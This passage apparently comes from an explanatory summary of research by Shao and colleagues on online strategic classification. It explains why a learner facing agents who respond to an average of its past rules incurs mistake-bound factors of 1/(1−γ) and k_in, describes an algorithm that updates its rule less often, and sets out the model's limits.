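The factor 1/(1 − γ) comes from agents' memory. Suppose an agent at the centre of a small star can move to a left or a right leaf, and the learner has long accepted the left one. The learner then finds out from a mistake that it should accept only the right one. If it reveals its new rule, the next agent at the centre goes right. Otherwise, agents keep moving left, where the new rule rejects them, until the right leaf has the higher weighted average. This takes seven rounds for γ = 0.9 and 69 for γ =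 0.99. Accepting both leaves in the meantime would mean accepting undeserving agents at the left leaf.

The factor k_in comes from agents who move although they can't gain anything. When the rule is revealed, a rejected agent has normally stayed put, so the learner sees its original input. An agent who has to guess the rule may move to another rejected point, and the learner then can't tell where it came from. Shao and colleagues show that such moves alone can cause the factor of k_in, even when the rule is public. Suppose several inputs can all move to x₀, and only agents from one of them deserve acceptance. If the learner rejects everything and a deserving agent moves to x₀ anyway, the learner can't tell from its mistake which input deserves acceptance.

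The learner can limit the damage by changing its rule less often. The algorithm of Shao and colleagues keeps the same rule until it has made a fixed number of mistakes (12 when γ = 0.9). By then, older rules make up less than a third of the weighted average, so agents respond as if they knew the current rule, except in how they choose among equally good points. The learner then updates the rule using the latest mistake and restarts the count.

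The lower bounds show that each of the two factors is unavoidable in some cases, but they don't show that both are ever unavoidable in the same case. The results also depend on agents knowing every past rule and responding to the average in exactly this way. If agents sometimes choose a point that looks slightly worse to them, the learner can make infinitely many mistakes even in the realizable case. The model doesn't cover a bank that has never disclosed any of its rules, because its applicants have no past classifiers to average.
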